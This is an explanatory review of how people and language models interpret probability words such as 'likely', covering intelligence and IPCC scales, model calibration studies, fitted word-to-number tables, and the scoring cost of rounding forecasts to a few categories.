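The choice of scale can change a forecast's score considerably. The midpoint of "likely" is 67.5% on the US scale, 75% on NATO's and 83% on the IPCC's. If the event doesn't happen, those midpoints give Brier scores of 0.46, 0.56 and 0.69 respectively, where lower is better.

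### Do the scales match how people use the words?

Committees of experts wrote most of these scales without measuring how anyone used the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built alternatives from data. About 340 Americans gave the lowest, best and highest probability for each of four phrases. For each person, the researchers drew a triangular membership function that rises from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the best and falls back to 0 at the highest. (The weighted average W of a triangle is the mean of its three numbers, so 60%, 80% and 90% give about 77%.) They then averaged each phrase's triangles and put the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their average curves crossed.

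The resulting ranges were 0–15% for "very unlikely", 15–40% for "unlikely", 40–75% for "likely" and 75–100% for "very likely". When British and Australian participants interpreted sentences from an IPCC report, their best estimates fell inside these ranges a little under half the time, but inside the IPCC's own ranges only about a quarter of the time, even though they had access to the IPCC's table. Part of the gain comes from "very likely" covering 25 percentage points instead of 10. "Likely" starts as low as 40% only because the list has no phrase for the middle of the scale, so the boundaries depend on which other words are available.

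The same researchers had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, fitted eight phrases. They built a scale from these ratings and checked it against the judgments of 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the judgments fell inside its ranges, compared with 56% for the British Defence Intelligence scale and 53% for the US scale.

The US scale is better than that result suggests. It did worse almost entirely at the extremes, and on a shorter list without "remote chance" and "almost certain", Ho and colleagues found 81% agreement for the US scale and 79% for the data-based one. None of the British analysts' judgments of "remote chance" fell in the US range of 1–5%, but if they also answered in steps of 10, hardly any could have. The British scale has more serious problems. Only 24% of the judgments of "probably" fell in its narrow range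 of 55–70%, and it has no phrase for some probabilities, such as 87%.

### Printing the numbers next to the words

Even a sensible scale helps little if readers don't look at it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, describe an early test by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009). Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, a second could consult the IPCC's table at any time, and a third saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's estimates matched the scale better than those of the other two groups and were less drawn towards 50%. Later experiments, including one with samples from 24 countries, confirmed the advantage of putting the range in the sentence.

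Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the comparison for the US scale with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for the probability phrase in each. The main measure was how much a person's range overlapped the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

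| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| The range on hovering over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| The range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover text had little effect, partly because fewer than half the participants used them. But even among those who did, the overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the hover text. Link users opened the table for an average of two of the eight statements, and hover-text users opened the text for four or five. Participants also varied more in how they read "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than in how they read "likely" and "very likely".

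The overlap measure penalizes precise answers. Mandel and Irwin point out that someone who reads "even chance" as 45–55% on a scale that allows 40–60% scores only 50%, despite being entirely within the range. Measuring the share of best estimates that fall inside the range avoids this problem. For the US scale, that share was 59% with no numbers shown. In a 2012 experiment by Budescu and colleagues with the IPCC scale, it was only 30%, even with the numbers in the sentence. The gap suggests that a scale's fit with ordinary usage matters a great deal, though the comparison is loose because the samples and subjects differed.

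### Words, numbers or both

If printing a range helps so much, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people and the NATO scale. Participants first saw the scale, then read about 1,000 displaced civilians and an analyst's forecast that half of them would survive, or that half would die. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), the corresponding range, or both. The overlap measure here counted only how much of a participant's own range lay inside NATO's, so it did not penalize precise answers.

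Average overlap was 40% with words, 75% with numbers and 72% with both, and the last two didn't differ significantly. With words alone, the median reading of both "likely" and "unlikely" was at or very near 50%, although participants had seen the scale moments before. Of those who saw only words, 37% answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both formats and 6% of those who saw only numbers.

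People probably don't usually read "likely" and "unlikely" as almost the same probability. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, they read the words in context as 73% and 29% on average. Mandel and Irwin's forecast also contained the word "half", which could have led some people to answer 50% when they had no other figure to go on. After the researchers excluded answers around 50%, the medians moved into the official ranges. But answers still matched the scale less well for words than for numbers, so the advantage of numbers doesn't depend on the answers around 50%.

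Mandel and Irwin conclude that organizations should give numbers without the words. They cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when they read a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the figure alone. Readers could also easily mistake the range in "likely (60–90%)", which only defines the word, for the analyst's own margin of uncertainty about the event.

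Ho and colleagues prefer to keep both words and numbers, partly because people differ in which format they like, but they would let forecasters give a narrower range than the official one when the evidence allows. A forecaster might write "very likely, between 90% and 95%". This gives a scorer more information than the standard range, which is already in the table. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put a single number after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts resisted at first, partly because numbers might look like scientific measurements, but got used to them and gave closer attention to their judgments of probability.

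## What probability words mean to language models

Researchers have measured what probability words mean to a language model in two ways. One is to ask the model what number a word stands for, as the surveys did with people. The other is to collect answers in which the model used the word and calculate the share that were right. The two methods can give different numbers for the same word.

Early language models could barely tell probability words apart. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019. They took short descriptions, each paired with a conclusion whose probability people had rated, and wrote two versions of each conclusion. One used a fitting word, as in "it is certain that a man takes a picture", and the other used a word whose usual meaning was at least 40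 percentage points off. GPT-2 scored the fitting version higher 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, where guessing would get 50%. Two researchers who did the same task got about 90% right. RoBERTa reached 84% after further training on such examples, but today's much larger models seem to handle these words reasonably well without it.

### Asking models for a number

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 models on eleven probability expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". For each expression, they asked each model ten times for the probability that an event described that way will happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Mistral-7B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The human benchmark was the set of averages that Mosteller and Youtz published in 1990.

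On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and they agreed with people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word.

The gap for "possible" depends partly on the benchmark. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled a different set of human studies and got 46%. The prompt may also have contributed, because it described 50 as a coin flip, which could easily lead models to answer 50 for a word with no clear meaning.

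The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did for the other words between the fixed points. The effect shows up when the numbers for opposite words are added together:

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 |

The probabilities assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to less than 100%, at about 96% for models and 85% for people. The gap of almost 11 points means that models rate each word about 5 points higher on average than people do. Individual models vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points for this pair.

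Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that part of the shift may come from the age of the benchmark. In Kucharski's recent quiz, the average answers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 91.6, so those participants were closer to the models than to the older averages.

Nothing requires "likely" and "unlikely" to be symmetric around 50%, so a sum below 100 isn't a mistake in itself, but it does matter for scoring. If a forecaster calls an event "likely" and its opposite "unlikely", a table based on the older human averages converts these to probabilities that add up to 85%.

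Petridis and colleagues also found weak evidence that the shift was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones. They point out that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model meant. This concern is reasonable, but it assumes that the model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities that it gives when someone asks what the word means.

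In a second version, the researchers asked for a short explanation along with the number. Most models' answers varied less from run to run, but answers differed more between models, and the upward shift remained. Several strong models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent on "possible", possibly because writing an explanation leads a model to settle on a different sense of the word each time.

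A few of the answers that included explanations were badly wrong. For "impossible", GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave a number near zero, sometimes 50% for lack of context, and at least once 90%, apparently because it had reversed the scale. The prompt already stated that higher numbers meant more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

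With ten answers per word, one answer of 90 instead of 0 raises the average by 9 points. Anyone building a table from a model's answers should therefore look at them individually, or at least use medians.

### From a number to a word and back

A model could give sensible numbers for words and still choose its own words badly. Petridis and colleagues tested the conversion from numbers to words and back. They drew 30 random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked each model for the word or short phrase that best described each one. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 80 becomes "very likely" and "very likely" becomes 88, the error is 8 points. They repeated this five times per number, for a total of 150 round trips per model.

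Two baselines help interpret the errors. A model that ignored the starting number and always ended at 50 would be off by 25 points on average, so an error above 25 is very poor. Even a perfectly consistent model will have some error if it uses only a few phrases. If it can end at only k different numbers, the error is smallest when they are evenly spaced, with each covering a range of width 100/k. The average distance from a random point in that range to its middle is a quarter of the width, or 25/k. With nine final numbers, the minimum error is about 2.8 points.

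The table shows ten of the 19 models. The last column shows approximately how many different phrases a model gave in five tries with the same starting number, calculated from the paper's measure of word choice.

| Model | Different final numbers | Minimum error | Actual error | Phrases in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
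| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 2.2 |

Larger models generally did better. Within the Gemma 4 family, for example, the error was 20.7 points for the 8B model and 7.6 for the 26B model. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

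Qwen-14B and the last three models in the table did worse than always ending at 50. To test whether their answers carried any information, the researchers shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times. For Mistral-7B, about 10% of the shuffles produced an error at least as low as the real one, so its round trips may be no better than chance. GPT-5.4-nano clearly beat the shuffles despite its large error, which is possible because answers spread across the whole scale can miss by more than answers fixed at 50. Its choice of phrases was fairly stable, so most of its error seems to come from turning phrases back into numbers.

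Unstable wording matters less if a model uses its different phrases as near-synonyms. Gemma 4 8B used almost three different phrases in five tries, the most of any model, but still beat the baseline of 25.

For the best models, converting a forecast from a number to words and back loses little accuracy. If the starting numbers were well-calibrated forecasts, an average error of 5 points would add at least 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. An average error of 15 points would add at least 0.0225, nine times as much. These figures apply when the model converts its own words back to numbers. Another reader's interpretation could add further error.

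### When the word is part of a sentence

Real forecasts use probability words in sentences, and the rest of the sentence can change how a model interprets the word. Two studies tested this on models that are now old.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, a model from the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text. They gave the models sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability that the event would happen. They compared the answers with a survey in which 123 people had assigned numbers to the same 17 probability expressions.

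GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points from the human median for "likely" and 10 points from it for "probable" and "unlikely", but the medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Some of the differences may come from the question, because asking the model for a forecast isn't quite the same as asking what the word means.

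Tang and colleagues also tried sentences about "he" or "she", such as one about taking the bus to work. Changing the pronoun made no significant difference, although "probably" came close to significance for GPT-4. Some of GPT-3.5's medians differed by 4 or 5 points between these sentences and the gender-neutral ones. But the sentences with pronouns described personal habits, while the others were mostly about events and places, so gender may not have caused the difference.

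The language of the prompt mattered more. For both GPT models, the English and Chinese medians for "highly likely" were 10 points apart. For "we doubt", the difference was 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. This may be a translation problem, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". The models also gave different medians on the same Chinese prompts. For "almost certain", ERNIE-4's median differed from GPT-3.5's by 11.5 points and from GPT-4's by 7.5. A table for English words may therefore not work for their translations.

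In another experiment, GPT-4 had to choose probability words based on data. One prompt listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked whether the next specimen's height "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" or "is almost certainly not" below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of the study's consistency measures, but its nearly perfect score on one measure came from choosing the same word even when the conditions changed.

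In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) separated the speaker's opinion from the model's by using sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asking how probable the statement was from the speaker's perspective. Readers know nothing about the boss's pets, so the answer should depend only on the probability word. The study compared 94 people in the United States with ten models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, two Llama 3 models, two Mixtral models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B.

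On these sentences, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than the average individual did. The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who gave the same one. GPT-4 averaged 24.4%, compared with 17.6% for individual people and a maximum possible score of 27.6%. The models' answers also varied less than people's. One model's interpretation of "likely" is therefore a fair guide to the average reader's, but it doesn't show how much readers disagree.

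The results changed when the statements were trivia that a model could check against its own knowledge. On average, the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speaker used the same words. People showed a much smaller difference. The gap between true and false statements was 49.5 points for "possible", while most models had a gap of around 6 for "uncertain". When a word conveys little about the speaker's view, the model can rely more on its own. A repeat with 400 science statements found the same bias in every model except Gemma 2B.

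This is a fault only when the task is to report what someone else meant. A model making its own forecast should combine an expert's "likely" with everything else it knows. But if a second model translates a forecaster's words into numbers, its own beliefs may change the forecasts before anyone scores them. A fixed conversion table avoids this problem. Petridis and colleagues deliberately left speakers and statements out of their test, so it doesn't show whether newer models still have the bias.

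### Fitting a table to a model's answers

The second way to find out what a word means is to measure how often the model is right when it uses the word, instead of relying on what the model reports. The result is a fitted table that gives each word a number. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses the simplest kind, in which a word's number is the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model writes "likely" in 40 answers and 26 of them are right, "likely" gets 26/40 = 65%.

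Duan and colleagues developed VOCAL, which extends this method to answers that contain several expressions, such as "I'm fairly confident" and "most likely". They first built a table for comparison, showing the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. It covers ordinary probability words, such as "likely" at 65.5%, and phrases about the speaker's confidence, such as "I think it's" at 63%.

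To combine studies, the researchers had to convert ranges and seven-point scales into probabilities, which produced some odd results. For example, "absolutely certain" came out at 92%, lower than "certain" at 96%. The table is a useful rough benchmark, but differences of a few points between entries probably mean little.

VOCAL replaces these human values with values learned from a model's answers. It gives each expression i an adjustable number cᵢ between 0 and 1, and the confidence c of an answer is the average over the expressions it contains. If "almost certain" currently has 0.9 and "I think" has 0.6, an answer with both gets c = 0.75. With z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the loss for that answer is:

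loss = −z × log(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − c)

At c = 0.75, the loss is 0.29 if the answer is right and 1.39 if it is wrong. The algorithm adjusts all the numbers to minimize the average loss.

When every answer contains exactly one expression, this gives the same result as counting. Suppose a word appears in n answers and r of them are right. The total loss is −r × log(c) − (n − r) × log(1 − c). Setting its derivative to zero gives r/c = (n − r)/(1 − c), so c = r/n. The loss function is needed only when expressions appear together, to divide the credit or blame among them.

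Rare expressions are a problem, because one or two answers can push their values to 0 or 1. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty for giving similar expressions different values:

penalty = γ × Σ Wᵢⱼ(cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Here Wᵢⱼ is the similarity of two expressions, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.005, controls the penalty's strength. The idea is sensible, but the similarity measure is based only on spelling: it is the share of three-letter sequences that two expressions have in common. "Likely" contains four such sequences and "unlikely" contains those four plus two more, so their similarity is 4/6 = 0.67. "Likely" and "probable" share none, so theirs is zero. The penalty therefore pulls "likely" towards its opposite but not towards its closest synonym. The pull is weak at such a low γ, but the penalty probably doesn't help much with rare words either.

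### How well fitted tables work

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several smaller open models, on school mathematics, science, medicine, trivia and everyday physical problems. None of the questions involved forecasting. The researchers prompted the models to use uncertainty expressions from a list in their answers. They fitted the tables on 300 questions from each dataset and tested them on up to 1,000 others.

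The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, so a table can score well even if all its numbers are too high.

The human table did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on science questions, it beat two standard uncertainty measures that need several sampled answers. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to come with more confident words. The fitted table raised this to around 0.6. It also improved results for the other models and datasets, though usually by less.

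Fitted tables also had a higher AUROC than measures that use the token probabilities of a single answer in five of six comparisons. For example, on hard arithmetic problems with DeepSeek-V3.1, the table scored 0.715 and the two rival measures scored 0.520 and 0.567. Methods that sample five answers and check whether they agree did about as well as the tables overall and often better on trivia. The comparison somewhat favours the tables, because they were fitted to questions with known answers and the rival measures weren't.

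With each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's fitted tables had an average expected calibration error of 0.131 on three datasets, about the same as the best alternatives. The researchers then fitted a second curve from each measure's scores to the observed accuracy, keeping the scores in the same order, which reduced the error to 0.028 for the tables and to between 0.036 and 0.057 for the other measures.

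The instruction to include uncertainty expressions may produce hedges that don't reflect any doubt. In all five samples under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered a question about how to trigger a sneeze. When instructed to include uncertainty expressions, it gave the same answer but added that it was "not completely confident". A fitted table can correct for these hedges on average, but it can't be used to identify which hedges reflect real doubt.

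### Why a fitted table may fail elsewhere

The fitted values themselves are often strange. The following table compares some of them with the human values:

| Expression | People | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% | 88% | – |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% | – | – |
| Likely | 66% | 0% | – | 99.7% |
| I think | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
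| Not completely confident | – | – | 76% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that models and people mean different things by these words. Some of the differences may be real, but many seem to result from too little data. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o's "likely" answers are always wrong. In GPT-4o's table for science questions, eight expressions, including "because" and "very likely", share the same value. In GPT-3.5's medical table, "highly probable" gets 100% and "highly likely" gets 0.8%.

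Even simple counting needs a fair amount of data. If a word's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 10 answers has a standard error of about 14 points, and one from 30 answers about 8. One remedy is to start from the human value and adjust it gradually as answers come in. If the human value of 66% for "likely" counts as much as ten answers, three wrong answers with that word would lower its value to 6.6/13 ≈ 51% instead of 0%.

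More data wouldn't solve every problem, because the right value for a word depends on the questions. Suppose a model writes "likely" in 40% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. On an easy set where it gets 80% right, the accuracy of its "likely" answers is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 89%. On a hard set where it gets 40% right, the same calculation gives 57%. The model uses the word the same way in both sets, but a table of word values based on the easy set would be 32 points too high on the hard one. The same would happen with forecasts if a much larger share of events came true in one set of questions than in another.

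In practice, models also seem to change how they use the words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and finding the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over the sentences in which the model used a given expression. This measures self-agreement, so it doesn't show whether the answers were right.

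For GPT-5, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences with a mean error of 11 points when they came from the same dataset and 26 points when they came from a different one. The error was larger across datasets for all 13 models, though by only 2 points for Qwen3-32B and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For several models, the confidence behind the expressions was also higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, as expected from the calculation above.

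For most of the models, the order of the expressions was less consistent across datasets when the absence of a hedge was not counted as an expression. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between the rankings from different datasets was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan included it and 0.27 without it. This model mostly distinguishes between hedging and not hedging, so its choice of one hedge over another carries little information that holds across different kinds of questions.

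Using one model's table for another model is also risky. Duan and colleagues fitted tables on one model's answers to science questions and tested them on another's. The AUROC values were between 0.60 and 0.72, about as good as those from a table fitted on the tested model itself, so models seem to rank expressions by confidence in broadly similar ways. But AUROC depends only on the order, so a table from another model could still give every word the wrong number.

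Forecasters often need the word "unlikely", but models rarely use it to describe their own answers, and it doesn't appear in any of the three fitted tables that Duan and colleagues published. A table for forecasts should therefore be fitted to the same model's forecasts on similar questions that have already been resolved.

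## How models use a numerical scale, and what a short word list loses

Models use only a few of the 101 numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, so their numerical forecasts are less precise than the scale allows. Official word scales have about seven steps, and for most forecasts a short list of well-chosen categories loses little accuracy. The main exceptions are forecasts by very good forecasters and forecasts of very rare events.

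### Which numbers models choose

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions with known answers. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematical word problems and common misconceptions, but none were forecasting questions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Commonest rating | Its share of ratings | Share of the three commonest | Different values used |
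|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

The models were right less often than these high ratings implied. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it answered 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it answered 95. Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

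The clustering near the top is unsurprising when models rate their own answers, and it may not appear in forecasts. The preference for round numbers is more likely to carry over to forecasts. Although only 21 of the 101 possible values are multiples of five, they made up 89% to 97% of ratings, depending on the model.

People also round their forecasts, though less than models do. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that 49% of 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

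Changing the ends of the scale didn't get rid of the round numbers. When Dai and Wang used ranges such as 0–73 and 14–86, multiples of five still made up 69% to 83% of the ratings. With a range of 3–38 they made up 58% to 68%, and 9% to 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range. Models also adapted badly when the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and kept the top at 100, where 90 is three-quarters of the way from no confidence to certainty. The models kept answering near the top, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that instead tells the model not to favour round numbers.

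Dai and Wang attribute models' preference for round numbers to how often those numbers occur in training text. As evidence, they show that in two models, multiples of five account for over 90% of the probability assigned to the most likely next tokens. This shows that the preference is strong, but not what causes it.

Frequency can't be the full explanation, because some models avoid round numbers in other tasks. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models pick a number when free to choose. When the range was 1 to 30, models trained to follow instructions chose multiples of ten only about 6% as often as random picking would. Models without that training didn't avoid them. People usually write "90% sure" rather than "87% sure", and it seems more likely that models have learned to express confidence the same way.

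### Longer and shorter scales

Dai and Wang also varied the length of the scale. Their main measure, meta-d′, shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The researcher picks a cutoff, finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above it, and converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The sensitivity is the position for right answers minus the position for wrong answers. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers are above the cutoff, the positions are 1 and 0, so the sensitivity is 1. A sensitivity of 0 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

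| Scale | Average sensitivity, seven models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 |

For every model, 0–20 was the best scale and 0–5 the worst. The models' accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the difference is in the ratings. The seventh model, Llama 3 8B, appears only in this comparison.

The advantage of the 0–20 scale may be partly an artefact of the cutoffs, which were at 90% and 95% of each scale. With the 90% cutoff, any rating from 91 to 100 counts as high confidence on the 0–100 scale, but only a 10 does on the 0–10 scale and only a 5 on the 0–5 scale. A confidence of about 95% could therefore count as high on one scale but not on another. But expected calibration error, which doesn't depend on these cutoffs, was also lowest on the 0–20 scale for all six main models, at 2 to 4 percentage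 points less than on the 0–100 scale.

A bigger problem is that some of the published figures are incompatible. Gemini was right 78% of the time overall and 79% of the time when it answered 100, so a rating of 100 carried almost no information. Since two-thirds of its ratings were 100, its AUROC couldn't be much above 0.6 even if its other ratings were perfectly ordered, but the paper reports 0.79. The counts of round numbers are simpler and easier to trust than the comparison of scale lengths.

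### What a category costs

The cost of using a few categories can be calculated exactly for a calibrated forecaster. If a coarse scale replaces a forecast p with another number m, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (p − m)²

The term p(1 − p) is the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast without the replacement, so the replacement raises the expected score by (p − m)². Averaged over all the forecasts in a category, this increase is smallest when m is their mean, and it then equals their variance.

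If forecasts are spread evenly over a category of width w, their variance is w²/12. With k equal categories, the width is 1/k, so the cost is 1/(12k²):

| Equal categories | Rise in expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.0093 |
| 5 | 0.0033 |
| 7 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 0.0008 |
| 20 | 0.0002 |

Evenly spread, calibrated forecasts have an expected score of 1/6 (about 0.167) before rounding. Rounding them to five equal categories makes the score about 2% worse, and rounding to seven makes it 1% worse. When forecasts are evenly spread, unequal categories worsen the score more than the same number of equal ones. The US intelligence scale, with its wide "likely" and "unlikely" categories, worsens it by about 0.0033, as much as five equal categories do.

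These losses are small compared with the loss from misunderstanding a word. Consistently mistranslating a word by 10 points loses 0.01, three times as much as using only five categories. For typical forecasts, knowing what a model means by "likely" matters more than giving it a longer list of words.

Small rounding errors can matter more when someone uses the forecast in a further calculation. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of estimating the value of preventing famine in South Sudan. Rounding the risk of famine from 12% to 10% makes the estimated benefit one-sixth too low, and that error carries into every later step.

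### Why rare events suffer more

The Brier score treats a 9-point error the same anywhere on the scale. The *logarithmic score* doesn't. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better, and it heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an event that happens. For a calibrated forecaster, replacing p with m raises the expected logarithmic score by:

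p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)) ≈ (p − m)² / (2m(1 − m))

The approximation holds for small errors. Its denominator shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1, so the same error worsens the expected logarithmic score more near the ends of the scale. For example, five equal categories could turn a forecast of 41% into 50% and one of 1% into 10%. Each change raises the expected Brier score by 0.0081, but the expected logarithmic score rises by 0.016 for the first and 0.071 for the second.

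A narrower category at the end of the scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a forecaster uses "almost no chance" for two equally common kinds of event, with probabilities of 0.1% and 3.9%, and the translation table converts the phrase to 2%. The expected Brier score is only 2% worse than with the exact probabilities, but the expected logarithmic score is 14% worse. Someone buying insurance would care a great deal that one event is 39 times as likely as the other.

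The right score depends on what the forecasts are for. The Brier score gives little weight to the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 4% risk, which is reasonable if nothing important depends on that difference. For disasters the difference matters, so a short word list is a poor choice. A 0–20 scale has the same weakness, because it has no value between 0% and 5%.

### Rounding the forecasts of a large tournament

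Real forecasters aren't perfectly calibrated, so rounding could improve their scores by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The data covered 1,832 people and 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed.

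Everyone had answered in numbers. The researchers replaced each number with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. They tried four sets of categories: the seven steps of the US intelligence scale, seven equal steps, three steps (as in low, moderate and high confidence), and two steps (as when a report says only "we assess" that something is true). The table shows the average percentage by which scores got worse.

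| Forecasters | Original Brier score | US scale | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

For forecasters as a whole, the loss of accuracy from rounding to seven steps is close to the loss calculated for evenly spread forecasts. The loss for superforecasters is much larger, but the percentages exaggerate it. A forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding to seven equal steps would turn it into about 7%, which scores 0.005, a fiftyfold increase but a small absolute difference. Averages of percentages are sensitive to such cases. The median increase for superforecasters with seven equal steps was 10%.

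For superforecasters, the US scale did much better than seven equal steps because its categories are narrow at the ends. Its "likely" and "unlikely" categories are wide, but that makes little difference if most forecasts are near 0% or 100%. So the placement of the boundaries can matter as much as the number of words.

Rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven equal steps improved the whole group's median Brier score by 0.5% and its median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many people had probably been too confident about these questions, and moving a forecast from 0% to 7% protects against a very large penalty. But rounding made superforecasters' scores worse in all seven parts of the scale. In comments to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said the gains in accuracy from precision were especially large for very rare events.

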